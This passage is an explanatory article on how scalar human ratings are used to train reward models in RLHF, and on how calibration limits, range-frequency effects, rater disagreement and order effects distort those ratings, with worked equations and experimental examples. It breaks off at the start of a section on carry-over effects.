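# Scalar Human Ratings in Reward Learning: Calibration, Order Effects and Rater Inconsistency

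## Scalar ratings and how a reward is learned from them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write what they want as a formula. For example, most people can recognise a helpful answer, but nobody has an equation for one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps for language models. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human judgements and use them to train a reward model, which gives any output a number. Finally, they use that number as the reward and adjust the language model so that its answers earn more of it.

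Two forms of judgement matter most here. A scalar rating is a single number that a person gives to one output, such as 7 out of 10. A pairwise choice records only which of two outputs is better. Ratings seem to carry more information because they also indicate the size of the difference, with a larger gap between a 7 and a 3 than between a 7 and a 6, but people have no fixed unit for the quality of an answer.

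### From a 7 to a reward

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to sleep better. The chatbot recommends a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a dark, quiet room. A rater reads the exchange and gives the answer 7 out of 10. The developers store the question, the answer and the rating, and collect thousands more such records from many raters.

The reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open chatbot model, and added a layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Before training, that number is unrelated to the answer's quality. During training, the model might output 5.5 for the sleep answer, and its weights are then adjusted to move the output towards 7. After enough records, the model also gives sensible numbers to answers that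 no rater has read. Reinforcement learning needs this because it uses far more scores than people could supply.

The chatbot now trains against the reward model, without the raters. In the most successful run of Wang and colleagues, the chatbot wrote four answers to each question, the reward model scored all four, and the algorithm compared each score with the average of the other three. Answers that beat this average become more probable, and the rest become less probable. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models often learn to produce nonsense without such a penalty.

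The original 7 affects the chatbot only through the reward model, which Lambert calls at best a proxy for the real objective. If something other than quality raised the rating, and the reward model learned the same pattern, reinforcement learning will push the chatbot towards whatever raised it.

### The forms a rating takes

The coarsest rating is binary, like the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer. A Likert rating uses a short scale of ordered categories, usually 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues' raters used five categories numbered 0 to 4, where 4 meant perfectly helpful, 3 mostly helpful and 0 not helpful. A 0-to-10 scale offers more steps, and a slider offers a continuous range. In robotics, people can also give ratings while they watch. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes an earlier method in which people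 continuously signal how far a behaviour has progressed towards its goal. More steps help only to the extent that raters can use them consistently. For example, the difference between slider ratings of 71 and 74 is not informative if the same person would have ranked the two answers in the opposite order an hour later.

The term "Likert" causes confusion because some researchers also use it for graded comparisons, on scales from "A much better" to "B much better". A number on such a scale describes the gap between two outputs, so it is not a scalar rating of either.

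### Two ways to fit the reward

With scalar ratings the usual method is regression, which makes the reward model's output match the score as closely as possible. The training procedure minimises the squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-s_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is the answer to it, and $s_i$ is the score a rater gave that answer. The reward model's output is $r_\theta(x_i,y_i)$, where $\theta$ is the set of weights that training can change, and $N$ is the number of rated answers. For the sleep answer, an output of 5.5 against a score of 7 contributes $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the sum. An error twice as large would contribute four times as much.

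If three raters give one answer a 5, a 7 and a 9, the squared-error loss is smallest when the model predicts their mean, 7. Random errors therefore tend to average out as ratings accumulate, but a bias shared by all the raters remains in the mean. The loss also treats ratings as cardinal, meaning that they measure how much better one answer is than another. A step from 2 to 3 counts as much as a step from 7 to 8, whether or not raters use the scale that way.

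Pairwise choices give the regression no number to aim at, since they carry only ordinal information: which output is better. Developers fit them with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns choices into scores by making the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

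$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\bigl(r_\theta(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\theta(x_i,y_{l,i})\bigr)$$

The rater chose answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$, and the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma$ converts any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $N$ now counts pairs. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.73, and the pair adds 0.31 to the sum. If the two rewards are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the pair adds 1.31. Chess ratings similarly use the gap in points between two players to predict how often one beats the other.

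Only the difference between the two rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing. Wang and colleagues trained a regression model whose outputs mostly stayed between 0 and 4 and kept the meaning of the original categories. By contrast, their best Bradley-Terry model gave rewards from −33.50 to 2.654 on a standard test set, and one of those rewards means little without the rewards of other answers to the same question. The size of the gap between two rewards depends on how often raters agree. If 73% of them choose the first answer, the best-fitting gap is about 1. If all of them do, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap fits best.

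Neither loss is clearly better. Wang and colleagues collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers, so they could compare the two losses directly on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two answers first. Regression on the helpfulness scores reached 93.0, the plain Bradley-Terry loss 91.5, and a version that gave more weight to strong preferences 92.7.

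### From TAMER to pairwise choices

Human scores came first. Knox and Stone (2008) built *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a program that learned to play Tetris from a person's approval and disapproval. The person watched each move and could reward or punish it. The program used a simple linear model to predict that feedback, adjusted the model in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual reward, and chose the move with the highest prediction. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) formulates this as a regression that minimises squared error on feedback of −1, 0 or 1, so TAMER falls under the first of the two losses. By its third game, the program cleared about 66 lines on average. The self-taught programs in the comparison cleared five or fewer by then, though the best of them reached hundreds of thousands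 of lines after thousands of games.

A year later, Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, reported on nine people who had trained Tetris programs with two keys, one for good and one for bad. The program ignored silence, because a trainer who pressed nothing might have stopped paying attention. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that the feedback was a "moving target". As the program improved, its trainer would expect more, and a move that earned praise in the first game would earn none in the fifth. The concern that one behaviour can get different scores at different moments has existed since the method began. It is also part of the background to COACH, a later method that interprets the trainer's signal relative to the program's current behaviour (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human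 Feedback*).

Reward learning turned to pairwise choices with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Raters watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry loss and used it to train the system. On the simulated robots, 700 choices were enough to perform nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. To allow for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed that a rater answers at random one time in ten, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

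Christiano and colleagues avoided scores mainly because people found it "much easier" to be consistent in comparisons than in absolute scores, especially on the robot tasks, though they gave no measurement of this. They separately tested how well each kind of data trains a reward model. Comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks, while neither was consistently better on the Atari games. This result is not evidence about raters, because the scores came from the task's true reward function and contained no human error. They attributed the robot result to the widely varying size of the rewards, which makes regression hard even when every number is correct.

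Pairwise choices have dominated ever since. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, Lambert says that almost everyone now trains on pairwise data with the Bradley-Terry loss and keeps ratings as extra information. Human numerical ratings are still used in a few places. Lambert cites NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best examples of openly released human preference data, and the raters for HelpSteer2 scored each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity before comparing it with another. In robotics research, Kharyal and colleagues collected human ratings for two simulated tasks in 2026 and learned rewards from them. They see an advantage in ratings because a rater can call two attempts bad instead of having to choose between them. The large AI companies do not disclose how much they rely on numerical ratings, and Lambert calls the collection of this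 kind of data the most opaque part of the whole process.

### The charges against scalar ratings

Casper and colleagues put the case against scores most compactly, in a long survey of what can go wrong with RLHF. They grant that a scalar rating is much more expressive than a choice. They then make four charges:

- Scores can be poorly calibrated. Calibration here is the degree to which the same number stands for the same quality across items, moments and raters. Raters often do not know how to put a number on success.
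- Scoring takes more mental effort than comparing.
- Scores are more prone to inconsistency between raters.
- The order in which raters see the items biases the scores.

These claims still need testing, as the survey reports no measurements of its own on any of them. It gives no source for the first two and cites only one paper for the other two, by Yannakakis and Hallam from 2011, which predates current chatbots by a decade. The claim about effort is already disputed. Kharyal and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found ratings the less tiring of the two methods. The survey also doesn't give the size of any effect. An order effect of a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale would hardly matter, but an effect of two points could exceed the difference between a decent answer and a poor one.

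### A model of the score

To ask how large each error is, one has to separate it from the others. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, treat feedback as a measurement that depends on the state of the person who gives it, including how exhausted that person is. A simple version of the idea splits a score into four parts:

$$s = a_r + b_r\,q + c_t + \varepsilon$$

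The score equals the rater's offset, plus the rater's scale times the answer's quality, plus an order effect, plus random noise. The subscript $r$ marks the rater and $t$ the position in the session. Invented values show how the sleep answer, with a quality $q$ of 6.5, could have received its score of 7.

| Term | Meaning | Sleep answer | Later section |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_r$, offset | How high or low this rater scores in general | +1.0 | Calibration; disagreement between raters |
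| $b_r\,q$, scale times quality | How far this rater spreads scores for a given difference in quality | 0.8 × 6.5 = 5.2 | Calibration; disagreement between raters |
| $c_t$, order | The pull of earlier items and of the position in the session | +0.5, after a weak answer | Order of items |
| $\varepsilon$, noise | What changes when the same rater scores the same item again | +0.3 | Disagreement of raters with themselves |

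The parts add up to 7.0. Another rater with the same scale and an offset of −1, who had just seen a run of excellent answers ($c_t=-0.5$), would rate the same answer 3.7, or 4 if ratings must be whole numbers. A regression trained on both scores tends toward a value between them, with no information that the quality was the same both times.

Three of the four criticisms correspond to terms in this equation. Poor calibration means that $a_r$ and $b_r$ vary when they should be constant, inconsistency between raters means that they differ from person to person, and order bias is $c_t$. Effort has no term of its own, although a tired rater presumably produces more noise. In the simpler formal model in Casper and colleagues' own survey, feedback is a function of the person, the item and random noise, but not of what the person saw just before.

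The equation also shows why choices might be more consistent than ratings. If a rater chooses by mentally scoring both answers and subtracting, the offset cancels, and a positive scale cannot change which answer scores higher. Order effects cancel only if they affect both answers equally, and the noise remains.

The model is cruder than real raters in at least two ways. Quality has no natural unit, so we can measure a rater's offset or scale only relative to other raters or to an agreed reference. The equation also assumes that all raters are trying to report a single $q$. If one person wants the sleep advice short and another wants the reasons behind it, the gap between their scores reflects a real difference in what they value. Casper and colleagues criticize current methods for treating such differences as noise.

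## Why people's numerical scores are poorly calibrated

Even careful, fair raters cannot keep their offset $a_r$ and scale $b_r$ constant, because no external standard defines what a 7 means and they have to decide as they go. They can distinguish only a few levels of quality, stretch those levels to cover whatever items they happen to see, space them unevenly, and shift their standard as their expectations change.

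### How few levels people can keep apart

An absolute judgement places a single item on a scale without another item for comparison. In the 1950s, psychologists tested how well people make such judgements by playing listeners one tone at a time and asking them to identify it by number. Listeners never confused the tones in sets of two or three and rarely did in sets of four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. Even with 14 tones, their answers carried only about 2.5 bits of information, enough to sort tones into about six classes without error ($2^{2.5}\approx 5.7$). Similar experiments gave about five classes for loudness, four for the saltiness of a solution, and 10 to 15 for the position of a pointer between two marks.

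The same people can hear much finer differences when they compare two tones directly, and widening the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 hardly changed the result, so poor hearing does not explain the limit. People who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten when the series are mixed. One explanation is that people keep no lasting memory of absolute magnitudes and judge each item against the ones just before it, an effect the next section covers.

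A longer scale does not solve this problem. In the pointer experiment, some people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, while others could use only the positions that actually occurred. Both sets of answers carried nearly the same amount of information. A rater with a 100-point slider can therefore give 100 different scores without distinguishing 100 levels of quality.

The quality of a chatbot's answer has more dimensions than the pitch of a tone, and extra dimensions help people make finer distinctions to some extent. People who judged tones on six properties at once, including pitch, loudness and duration, could sort them into about 150 classes. But they rated each property separately, as the HelpSteer2 raters did, and a rater who has to fit everything into one number loses that advantage. Unlike an answer about sleep, each tone also had a correct number, so we can't infer from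 these experiments how many levels of helpfulness a rater can use, although they make it unlikely that the number is anywhere near 100.

### Scales that stretch to fit the set

With only a handful of levels to work with, a rater has to decide which qualities they should cover. The psychologist Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory describes how people do this. As Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, sets it out, a judgement is a compromise between two positions of the item within the set:

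$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i$$

The range value $R_i$ is the item's position on a scale from 0 (the worst item) to 1 (the best). The frequency value $F_i$ is the share of items that rank below it. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. A simple rescaling turns $J_i$ into a score.

Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and a rater scores the sleep answer, whose quality is 6.5, in two batches. In the first, quality ranges from 1 to 9 and 70% of the answers are weaker than the sleep answer, so $R$ is 0.69, $F$ is 0.70, and the answer scores 6.9 on a 0-to-10 scale. The chatbot then improves, and in a later batch quality ranges only from 5 to 9 and 25% of the answers are weaker. $R$ falls to 0.375 and $F$ to 0.25, so the same answer scores 3.1.

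In terms of the earlier model, changing the set of items has changed both $a_r$ and $b_r$. If only the range mattered, one unit of quality would raise the score by 10/8 = 1.25 points in the first batch and 10/4 = 2.5 points in the second. The frequency part also makes the relationship between quality and score nonlinear, because raters spread out their scores where many items are similar in quality.

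Parducci tested the theory with money, which comes with its own numbers. Participants turned over cards to win a few cents at a time, and rated each win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly near the top of that range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents per win, yet the first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second group's 3.4. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average as high as 4.5. The theory predicts almost exactly this. Averaging the formula over all items gives

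$$\bar J = 0.5 + w\,\frac{\bar S - M}{\text{range}}$$

where $\bar S$ is the mean of the items and $M$ is the midpoint of their range. For the first group, with $w=0.5$, that is $0.5 + 0.5\times(14-11)/20 = 0.575$, or about 4.5 on the seven-point scale. For the second group it is 0.425, or about 3.5. The formula also implies that better prizes can make people less satisfied. If half of the first group's 21-cent wins became 30-cent wins, the predicted average rating would fall from 4.5 to 4.0.

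The effect is also large outside the money experiment. Parducci lists ten comparisons from published experiments, with items as different as the size of squares and the sweetness of drinks. Changing the other items moved the rating of a middling item by 0.11 to 0.42 of the scale's length, or about one to four points on a 0-to-10 scale. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* reports further evidence from judgements of tips, wages and other people's personalities.

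Scores can depend on context even when both ends of the scale are fixed. In *Visual analogue scales, standard gambles, and relative risk aversion*, Robinson, Loomes and Jones-Lee (2001) had participants rank nine descriptions of states of health by how bad they were and then score them, with normal health fixed at 100 and death at 0. The set had two versions, which shared three injuries. Most of the other injuries healed completely in one version and left the victim disfigured or disabled in the other. Participants ranked the three shared injuries the same way in both versions, but gave them significantly lower scores when most of the other injuries were mild. Both versions had the same range, from normal health to death, so on Parducci's account the frequency part alone changed the scores.

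The scores people give to the output of AI systems also depend on which other systems they are rating. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) started from a test in which listeners had scored 187 systems, nearly all of them computer voices, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). New listeners then rated only the best 93, 46, 23 or 11 of these systems. In the original test, nobody had given a 1 to any recording from the best 11, but listeners who heard only those 11 systems gave many of their recordings a 1. The lowest system in this group scored 1.28 points less than it had originally, while the largest gain by any system in the new tests was 0.15.

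The new listeners did not stretch the scale all the way. They still gave high scores more often than low ones, although they had never heard the bad systems, so they must have been using some absolute standard. Stretching the scale did help distinguish the best 11 systems. The original test separated only two pairs of them with statistical significance, and the narrow test separated 25. A rater who sees only good answers uses the whole scale to tell them apart, but their scores are then no longer comparable with other raters' scores.

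That lost connection may already have distorted comparisons across years. Cooper and Yamagishi note that the speech system Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. The studies used different listeners, sentences and training data, so the drop is weak evidence at most, but it is what we would expect if competing systems had improved while Tacotron 2 stayed the same.

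Comparisons seem to be much less affected than numerical scores by the other items people are judging. *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) describes an experiment by De Ridder in which people judged the same images within larger sets of mostly good or mostly bad ones. The surrounding set had a negligible effect only when people compared images with each other.

Raters settle on a scale before they have seen the full set of items. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort series of 30 integers into five categories, one at a time, without knowing in advance how large the numbers would get. The average number in each category was much the same after five or ten items as after all thirty. The screen displayed a running average for every category, which chatbot raters don't get, so the experiment probably overstates how steady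 people are. If chatbot raters settle as quickly, the first few answers they rate in a session affect what they mean by a 7 for the rest of it.

### Unequal steps between categories

Even within one fixed set, a step from 2 to 3 may not represent the same improvement as a step from 4 to 5. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal numerical differences represent equal differences in the thing measured, whereas an ordinal scale gives only the order. *Ratings are overrated!* (Yannakakis and Martínez, 2015) argues that ratings are ordinal by nature and that the numbers are only labels. For example, the distance from "fairly" to "extremely" may exceed the distance from "moderately" to "fairly", and some people hardly use the extremes.

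Researchers can estimate the widths of answer categories by fitting a statistical model to many people's answers. *The importance of rating scales in measuring patient-reported outcomes* reports these estimates for eyesight questionnaires in logits, a unit based on the logarithm of odds. One questionnaire with six answers covered 3.68 logits, and its category widths were very uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.72. Another with five answers covered 2.93 logits, and its widths had a standard deviation of 0.38. Consecutively numbered answers can therefore be unevenly spaced, though the spacing is fairly even on some scales.

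Averaging ratings can hide differences in quality when the steps between scores are unequal. Suppose a rater gives a 3 to responses of quality 3, a 4 to those of quality 5 and a 5 to those of quality 6. One chatbot always earns a 4, while another earns a 3 half the time and a 5 the other half. Both average 4, but their average qualities are 5 and 4.5. Z-scoring, which puts each rater's scores on a common mean and spread, does not fix this because it rescales every step by the same factor.

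Raters are especially likely to decide for themselves what the middle of a scale means. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot's attempts at a card game from 1 to 10. The robot had to pick three cards that together satisfied the rules, and every board had one solution. Successes averaged 9.87, with very little spread. Failures averaged 4.20 with a standard deviation of 2.36, because the instructions didn't specify how to score a near miss. Some people gave credit for cards that belonged to the solution, others for the number of rules the selection met, and most for a mixture of the two. Each person was fairly systematic, and a simple formula based on these two factors explained an average of 84% of the variation in a participant's scores. When Georgiou and colleagues used the formulas to train models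 in simulation, the models learned the game significantly better from some of these reasonable scoring rules than from others.

### How an average can reverse a preference

Ratings can mislead even if all the steps on the scale are equal. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, proved this for the standard way of comparing text generators, in which people rate samples from each system and researchers average the ratings. They use the economics term "utility" for how good a text seems to the rater, and assume that a rater prefers the system with the higher average utility.

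A Likert rating rounds this utility to a whole number. In the proof it always rounds up, so any utility above 2 and up to 3 becomes a 3. Write $u$ for the utility, $s$ for the score and $d=s-u$ for the amount that rounding adds. With a bar for the average over a system's texts, the difference between two systems' average scores is

$$\bar s_X-\bar s_Y=(\bar u_X-\bar u_Y)+(\bar d_X-\bar d_Y)$$

Suppose the rater truly prefers X, so that $\bar u_X-\bar u_Y$ is positive. The scores reverse the preference exactly when

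$$\bar u_X-\bar u_Y<\bar d_Y-\bar d_X$$

In words, rounding must favour Y by more than the true advantage of X.

For example, suppose every text from X has a utility of 3.0, and texts from Y have a utility of 2.1 or 3.1 equally often. X is better on average, with 3.0 against 2.6. Rounding up to whole numbers gives every text from X a score of 3, but it gives texts from Y a score of 3 or 4, adding 0.9 each time. Y therefore averages 3.5, half a point more than X. Collecting more ratings would only increase confidence in the wrong answer, because the error comes from rounding and not from chance.

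The proof also works if people round to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up. Suppose X is always worth 3.4, so it scores 3. If Y is worth 2.6 or 3.6 equally often, its scores average 3.5, although its average utility is only 3.1. But the ranking can reverse only if the true averages are within one category of each other. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that this is common, since most new systems improve only slightly on old ones. They recommend continuous scales, which make the rounding steps much smaller.

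The proof does not show how often reversals occur. The example works because all of Y's texts lie just above a boundary. If both systems produce texts whose utilities spread evenly across each category, rounding adds about 0.5 to both averages and cancels out. A rater's inconsistency can also prevent a reversal, so perfectly consistent raters are the most exposed to this problem. Suppose that the rater's impression of each text varies at random by up to half a point in either direction before the rounding. Then X scores 3 or 4 equally often and averages 3.5, while Y averages 3.1, so the averages put the systems in the correct order.

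### The GPT-3 story experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also looked for the problem in practice, using stories by human writers and by four sizes of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). Each of 90 crowdworkers read stories by the human writers and all four models, written in response to the same five prompts, without knowing who had written which. They rated the stories from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that one writer, human or model, was better than another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky call the second method system-level probabilistic assessment, because people judge whole systems instead of single texts.

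They expected five results. Each model should beat the next smaller one, human writers should beat ada, and human writers and davinci should tie.

| Comparison | Expected result | Average difference in ratings | Average stated chance that the first is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage against ada | babbage better | +0.64 ** | 69% ** |
| curie against babbage | curie better | +0.32 | 63% ** |
| davinci against curie | davinci better | +0.24 | 57.5% ** |
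| ada against humans | humans better | −0.82 ** | 42% * |
| humans against davinci | no difference | −0.39 * | 54% |

The ratings recovered only two of the five expected results, while the chances people stated recovered all five. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the ratings did not represent people's true preferences.

That conclusion depends on the expected results being true. It's plausible that larger models write better stories, although davinci also had a later version number than the other three, so size may not have been the only difference. More importantly, the ratings put the models in the expected order, though two of the three differences between neighbouring models are too small to be significant.

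The only surprising result is that people rated davinci above the human writers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think this is probably wrong because earlier research found that people could not tell davinci's writing from a human's. But readers who can't tell who wrote two stories may still prefer one of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also cut the human stories to the length of the longest machine-written one, which could easily have removed an ending. The ratings may therefore reflect a real preference for davinci's stories over the human ones in this form.

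The comparison was also uneven, because participants rated only the first story by each writer but could draw on five stories per writer when they estimated the chances. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that lack of data cannot explain the result, since they calculate that all their tests had a statistical power of nearly 1. But they based that calculation on the differences they had observed. A test with that much power would almost certainly have found differences of that size significant, so the calculation is hard to reconcile with the result.

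The wording of the questions may also have helped the second method. The questions came in a fixed order, and all three about neighbouring models asked whether the larger one was better. In a separate experiment on images, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that some participants were more willing to call the first-named system better than to call it worse. They removed those participants from the image experiment but applied no such filter in the story experiment. People put the chance that humans beat davinci at 54% when the expected answer was 50%. A similar bias towards the first-named writer would account for about half of davinci's lead over curie. The experiment is decent evidence that one 5-point rating per writer is a coarse measure, but weak evidence that averaging ratings misrepresents what people prefer.

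### The case for treating ratings as intervals

Many researchers average ratings anyway, and can cite evidence in their defence. Yannakakis and Martínez recount that Norman showed in 2010 that Pearson's correlation, which treats ratings as intervals, was robust on a real dataset when compared with Spearman's, which uses only their order. If the uneven steps between ratings had mattered much, the two correlations should have differed noticeably.

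Other results also suggest that numerical scores can work despite uneven steps. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves report that an annual machine-translation competition tried 0-to-100 scores in 2016 and found that they ranked the systems much as pairwise choices did. Wang and colleagues' regression treated every step as equal and still slightly outperformed the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Uneven steps do cause error, but how much depends on the data, so Yannakakis and Martínez go too far when they call any method that treats ratings as numbers "fundamentally flawed".

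But Norman's defence covers only the spacing of the steps. Adding two points to every rating, or doubling every gap, leaves both correlations unchanged, so they cannot reveal whether a rater's whole scale shifted between two batches, as happened with the speech listeners. Such a shift directly affects a regression that learns the scores themselves. A high correlation also does not show that the scores measure value. Robinson and colleagues found that the range-frequency model might correct their health scores for context, but the corrected scores still had no stable relationship with utilities inferred from people's willingness to accept risks.

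### A standard that moves with the learner

Raters can also compare an item with things they remember. Pham, Faraji-Rad and colleagues (2015) argue from six studies in *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* that people who judge by feeling tend to compare things with each other, even when nobody asks them to, while people who reason about an item come closer to valuing it on its own. In one study, participants preferred to rank things on qualities such as tastiness and to rate them on qualities such as ease of preparation. If this carries over to chatbots, scores for charm should depend more on what the rater compares the chatbot with than scores for correctness do. When raters judge a learner, its own past behaviour is an obvious point of comparison.

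People who train a learner also use the numbers for more than measurement. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, a study from 2006, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They could not give it commands. They could only send rewards between −1 and 1 with the mouse, either for the situation as a whole or for a particular object. All but one succeeded, but their rewards did not behave like measurements of what the robot had just done:

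- Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. No correct step in the recipe could have earned this, so they were apparently telling the robot what to use next.
- On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive. Most people already favoured praise in the first quarter of the training, before the robot was doing much right, and several believed that it would learn better that way.
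- People gave more rewards per action as the training went on. Thomaz and colleagues had expected fewer, and interviews suggested that participants became more generous with feedback once they realised that it worked.

A person could give a reward of 0.5 to mean "well done", "keep trying" or "pick that up", but the learning algorithm treated it in every case as a measure of how good the current situation was.

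*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people give the same action different scores at different times, as Knox and Stone had suspected. Thomaz and colleagues had not tested this. Participants were asked to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and 50 (the highest reward). The dog learned nothing, because the researchers had programmed every move. For two rounds it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every group's dog took the acceptable path, a detour that avoided the green squares.

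The first step of that third round was identical for everyone. Trainers whose dog had previously behaved badly gave the step an average score of 9.8. Those whose dog had behaved acceptably gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had behaved well gave it −10.8. The first two groups differ by 28 points on a 100-point scale, with one praising the step and the other punishing it. TAMER, the Tetris program, cannot represent this difference because it assumes that feedback on an action does not depend on what the learner usually does.

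MacGlashan and colleagues therefore proposed a different reading of the number. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the learner's current way of choosing actions, and the advantage of an action is how much better it is than what that policy would do on average:

$$A^{\pi}(x,a)=Q^{\pi}(x,a)-V^{\pi}(x)$$

$Q^{\pi}(x,a)$ is the expected total future reward if the learner takes action $a$ in situation $x$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(x)$ is the expected total if it follows $\pi$ from the start.

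Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. While the learner almost always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 1 = +1 and deserves praise. Once the learner almost always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves criticism. Both signals are correct as advantages, but a regression that treated them as measurements of one fixed quantity would average them to 0.

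COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea. It does not fit a model to the feedback. It uses each signal $f$ at once, to make the action more or less probable:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(a\mid x)}$$

The fraction is the direction that moves the learner's weights $\theta$ to make the action more probable, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The weights move in that direction if the feedback is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. As the learner adopts a good action, the action's advantage shrinks to zero, so a trainer can stop praising it without doing harm. In MacGlashan and colleagues' work with a physical robot, TAMER could unlearn a behaviour when the trainer's praise tapered off.

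The dog experiment only partly fits this reading. A dog that repeats its usual acceptable step has an advantage of zero, but trainers gave it −18.3. They seem to have punished the lack of progress, or held the dog to the ideal path. COACH can tolerate some of this because its convergence proof requires the average feedback to equal $Q^{\pi}(x,a)$ minus a baseline, which can be any number that is the same for all actions in a given situation. A trainer who is 20 points too harsh about everything still pushes the learner in the right direction on average, because the harshness cancels just as a rater's offset cancels in a comparison of two answers.

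A reward model trained by regression on stored scores lacks this protection. The scores don't record what the rater expected when giving them, so the model treats praise for a bad dog's improvement and criticism of a good dog's lapse as two measurements of the same step.

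## How the order of items changes the scores

Trainers scored the same step by the virtual dog differently depending on how the dog had behaved earlier. Order can matter even when the items are unrelated. Someone who scores 100 chatbot answers in one sitting reads almost every answer right after another one, and reads some while fresh and others while tired. These influences make up the term $c_t$ in the model of the score.

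### Five mechanisms and their signs

Contrast moves a score away from the previous item, so an ordinary answer looks worse after a brilliant one. Assimilation moves a score towards the previous item because the rater notices what the two have in common. Anchoring shifts the score in the same direction as assimilation, but it happens because the rater starts from the previous score and adjusts it too little.

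The gambler's fallacy is the belief that even a short random sequence should look balanced. A rater who expects half the answers to be good, and has just approved four in a row, starts to expect a bad one. This looks like a contrast effect in the data, but the cause is the rater's earlier verdicts rather than the quality of the earlier items.

An item's position in a session can affect its score regardless of the items around it. At the start, cautious raters may stay near the middle of the scale to leave room for better or worse items. Later, raters' standards can drift, or they can get tired and take less care.

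| Mechanism | Link with the previous item or score | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Negative | None |
| Gambler's fallacy | Negative | None |
| Assimilation, anchoring | Positive | None, though practice may weaken the link |
| Early caution | None of its own | Good items lose and bad items gain at the start |
| Drift, fatigue | Positive if a tired rater keeps repeating one answer | The general level rises or falls |

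Contrast and assimilation can cancel out when averaged across raters. If half the raters push each score away from the previous one and the other half pull it closer, the average correlation between neighbouring scores can be zero even though order has distorted every score. A small average effect therefore doesn't guarantee that individual scores are free of order effects.

Order can also matter within a single long item. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) cites psychological work predicting that people who rate a whole conversation give extra weight to its beginning (primacy) and end (recency). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists both effects among biases that could influence human raters in RLHF, but does not measure them.

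### Carry-over from the previous item

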